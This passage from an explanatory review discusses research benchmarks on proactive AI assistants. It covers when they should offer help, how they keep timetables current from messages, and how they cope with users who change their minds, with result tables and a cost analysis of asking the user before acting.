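One difference between the two kinds of data is timing. People tend to consult a chatbot several times in quick succession and then not at all for a long time. Tang and colleagues measure this with a burstiness score,

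$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

where μ is the average gap between uses and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The score is 0 when uses occur at random and approaches 1 when they are tightly clustered. People scored 0.79. A language model that decided when a simulated user would consult a chatbot scored 0.17, even though it chose from the same possible moments. An assistant trained on its choices would therefore learn an unrealistic pattern of need, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the 12-point difference in accuracy comes from timing.

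### A difficulty the user did not have

In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, asking a model to reason step by step before answering led it to make a hasty guess that it avoided when answering directly. A user was browsing in Microsoft Edge with several tabs open, including one about Google's chatbot Gemini. When the model answered directly, it correctly predicted that she didn't need help. When it reasoned in steps, it inferred that someone with so many pages open might have "information overload" or need to compare them, and concluded that she needed help finding information.

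The instructions made this mistake more likely. The model had to describe what the user was doing, then analyse what problems or needs she might have, before judging whether she needed help. Almost anyone at a computer might have some problem. Contented people often have several tabs open too, so the open tabs should hardly change the probability that she needed help.

Reasoning in steps made one model too eager to see needs but made another miss most of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 87% of needs, up from 81%, but raised more false alarms. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B detected only 17%, down from 94%. Both models became less accurate overall.

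The test doesn't measure whether users would have welcomed an offer. A user might have been glad of help without opening a chatbot, or might have opened one and still preferred to ask in her own time. To find out, researchers would have to run the assistant while people work and record how they respond, which Tang and colleagues suggest as a next step.

### Acting when nothing has changed

*PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the assistant the more definite job of keeping a user's timetable up to date by reading her messages. At each interval, the assistant may add, change or delete events, or do nothing. This makes mistakes easier to identify, since the timetable is either right or wrong. However, the messages are synthetic, written by a language model from planned sequences of proposals, changes and cancellations.

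DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable in 96.5% of the intervals that needed no change, and left it alone in 21.9% of the intervals that did need one. Human participants made no needless changes and missed 1.6% of the necessary ones. They produced a completely correct timetable 90.5% of the time, compared with 27.2% for DeepSeek-R1, the best model, and 26.7% for GPT-5.1.

Instructing DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason about whether a response was necessary sharply reduced its rate of needless changes, to 26.5% according to the results table or 40.8% according to the text. This need not contradict the browsing example, where the model was instructed to look for problems the user might have rather than to check whether there was anything to do. The studies also used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to test the wording of such instructions before blaming or crediting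 reasoning in general.

Cancellations caused particular trouble because people often express them indirectly. In one example, a user called Jerry says he will no longer attend an activity. The assistant removes his name from the list of participants but leaves the activity in his timetable, which should show only what he plans to attend.

GPT-5.1 missed other changes that were only implied, for example by a request to "invite the same people" as last time. In cases chosen because they had caused such errors, it made 56% of the necessary changes. This rose to 76% when the messages named the people, and to 88% when they included a reminder to update the timetable. An assistant that is supposed to notice changes by itself can't rely on such reminders, but the improvement suggests that GPT-5.1 could often make the right change once told that one was needed.

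The models also got a larger share of their changes wrong when Li and colleagues added conversations in which people tried and failed to arrange something. The toddlers who completed an adult's failed act were right to ignore the failure, but a timetable has to record what people finally agreed, even if everyone wanted a lunch they couldn't arrange.

### Holding back an offer

An assistant can also generate a suggestion and then decide not to show it. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that makes two checks before it interrupts. It compares successive camera images to see whether the wearer is looking steadily at something or just walking past it. It also withholds a suggestion that is too similar to a recent one.

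The team tested the system on 92 hours of recordings from 20 people, who had marked when they would have wanted help. Removing the checks raised false alarms by 5.3% and nearly doubled the number of suggestions, but hardly changed F1. A designer who looked only at F1 might therefore conclude that the checks are useless and overlook the extra messages the wearer would have to read.

The checks can't determine whether the wearer wants the kind of help being offered. The system offered price comparisons to someone who wanted them for electronics but not for cheap everyday items, and she may have looked at both equally steadily. Yang and colleagues therefore also record what users say about past suggestions, so the assistant can learn, for example, that someone doesn't want timetable reminders at a particular bus stop.

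### When the user changes her mind

In all these tests, the agent has to infer what someone wants. But even users who state what they want may do so gradually and change their minds along the way. Someone might ask for a program in Java, forbid outside libraries, switch to Python and then drop the rule about libraries. By the end, the agent has been given all the information it needs, but some of the earlier instructions no longer apply.

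Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark, IntentFlux, to measure how well agents handle users who do this. They took tasks whose answers could already be marked, such as programming and arithmetic problems, and worked backwards from each to a conversation that ends with the original task. In the conversation, the simulated user gives some details that she later replaces and some requirements that she later withdraws. Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the mark.

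They ran 627 tasks in three versions.

| Version | Replaced details, on average | Withdrawn requirements, on average | Mean score, out of 1 | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.476 | 38% |
| Medium | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.419 | 33% |
| Hard | 2.24 | 2.50 | 0.384 | 30% |

The hard conversations were also nearly three times as long as the easy ones, so length might explain the fall. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the complete task in the first message, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. It scored 0.734, compared with 0.778 when it received the task in a single message and 0.469 in equally long conversations in which the task changed. Length therefore explains little of the loss. But this check also removed the need to piece the task together from several messages, so outdated instructions may not explain all of the remaining difference.

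Eight models then attempted a fixed set of 125 tasks. They got between 58% and 64% fully correct when they received each task all at once, and between 18% and 26% in the hard conversations.

Some of the agents' mistakes were more complicated than obeying an instruction the user had withdrawn. When the user dropped a requirement, the agents often correctly left it out of the answer but still failed. When the user replaced a detail in a tool-use task, a common mistake was to enter the new value in the wrong field. Scores fell overall from the easy version to the hard one, but they rose slightly on these tool-use tasks.

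### Switching to a different task

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses a similar method but also lets the user move on to a related task. For example, she might look for a restaurant in New York, change the place to Brooklyn, mention that she is vegan and then ask the agent to book a table. Each conversation includes two new details, two changed details and two switches of task, and ends with a task whose answer an existing test can check.

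The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first with the whole task in one message and then with the changing conversation.

| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
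| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

Every model in the table lost between 16 and 19 percentage points on arithmetic problems that it could nearly always solve when it received them in one piece.

GPT 5.1's score of zero in software repair is weaker evidence that it misunderstood the user. Tack and colleagues found that it easily used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per message and ran out of time, mostly searching through files instead of changing or testing them. DeepSeek V3.2, whose score didn't fall, was allowed 200. There were only 50 software tasks, so the small differences between the other models could be due to chance.

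When a user changes her mind, an agent may act on an outdated instruction if it keeps everything she has said, but if it starts afresh, it may lose track of the fact that she is vegan when she moves from finding a restaurant to booking one. Uber's program started afresh in this way whenever it reclassified Herzberg. The agent needs to judge each earlier statement separately, because one message may cancel part of a request and leave the rest unchanged.

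### Keeping a list of what still applies

The agent still has to make that judgement when the conversation is shortened, since a summary can keep an old instruction alongside its replacement. Zhang and colleagues therefore built StateForge, which uses a model to add, replace or remove items in a list of current requirements after each message. It also removes any conclusions that depended on a requirement the user has dropped. If the user gives up on Java, for example, StateForge should also remove a decision to use a Java testing tool.

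They compared it with other approaches on the 125 fixed tasks, using the medium version of the conversations and the same model throughout.

| What the model worked from | Mean score, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| A running summary | 0.354 |
| A version compressed in two stages | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfectly accurate list | 0.549 |
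| The complete task in one message | 0.778 |

StateForge improved the score by 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.17. A perfect list of what the user wanted would have improved it further, so StateForge's list still contained mistakes. But even with a perfect list, the model did much worse than when it received the task in one message. Keeping the old conversation in context apparently caused errors even when the list was correct.

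The list itself may not be what helped, because StateForge also checks the format of the answer and can make the model try again. Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two simpler methods that restate the conversation using the same amount of computation, and found no significant difference. Restating the conversation might therefore work as well as making an explicit list, although a test with 125 tasks could easily have missed a modest advantage.

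In a separate test, an agent used tools to carry out tasks such as ordering deliveries. Its partial-credit score was 0.103 lower when the request changed during the conversation than when it received the final request directly. This loss disappeared when the simulated user restated the full request at the end. Real users seldom do that unprompted, but an agent could summarize the request and ask the user to confirm it before acting.

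### Asking before acting

None of these conversation tests can measure how much asking the user would help, because an unsure agent has to guess or do nothing. The simulated users of Zhang and colleagues and of Tack and colleagues reveal their changes on a schedule, so even an agent that asked a good question early would have to wait for the answer. In Tang and colleagues' test, the agent can only say yes or no to whether the user needs help. Li and colleagues' assistant can change the timetable but can't check with its owner.

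Horvitz's rule gives a rough estimate of how much the user could gain if the agent were able to ask her first. When DeepSeek-V3.2 deleted an event from a timetable, it was right 38% of the time. Suppose that removing a cancelled event is worth 1 to the user, wrongly deleting a meeting does 4 of harm because she misses it, and having to answer a question does 0.2 of harm. On average, each deletion then leaves her 2.1 worse off, whereas asking "Is the hike still on?" would leave her 0.18 better off.

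About 97% of DeepSeek-R1's deletions were correct, which is high enough for it to act without asking under the same assumptions. But it made only 47% of the deletions it should have made. It might do better if it kept deleting events when the cancellation is clear and asked about the ones it now leaves alone. To do that, it would have to recognise doubtful cases, and these scores don't measure whether it can.

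Asking questions is less attractive for an assistant that watches a screen, because each question interrupts the user. If an offer has a 34% chance of being wanted, asking is worthwhile only when the harm from the interruption is less than 34% of the benefit of the help. A small icon that the user can ignore might meet that condition, but a message that covers her work probably would not.
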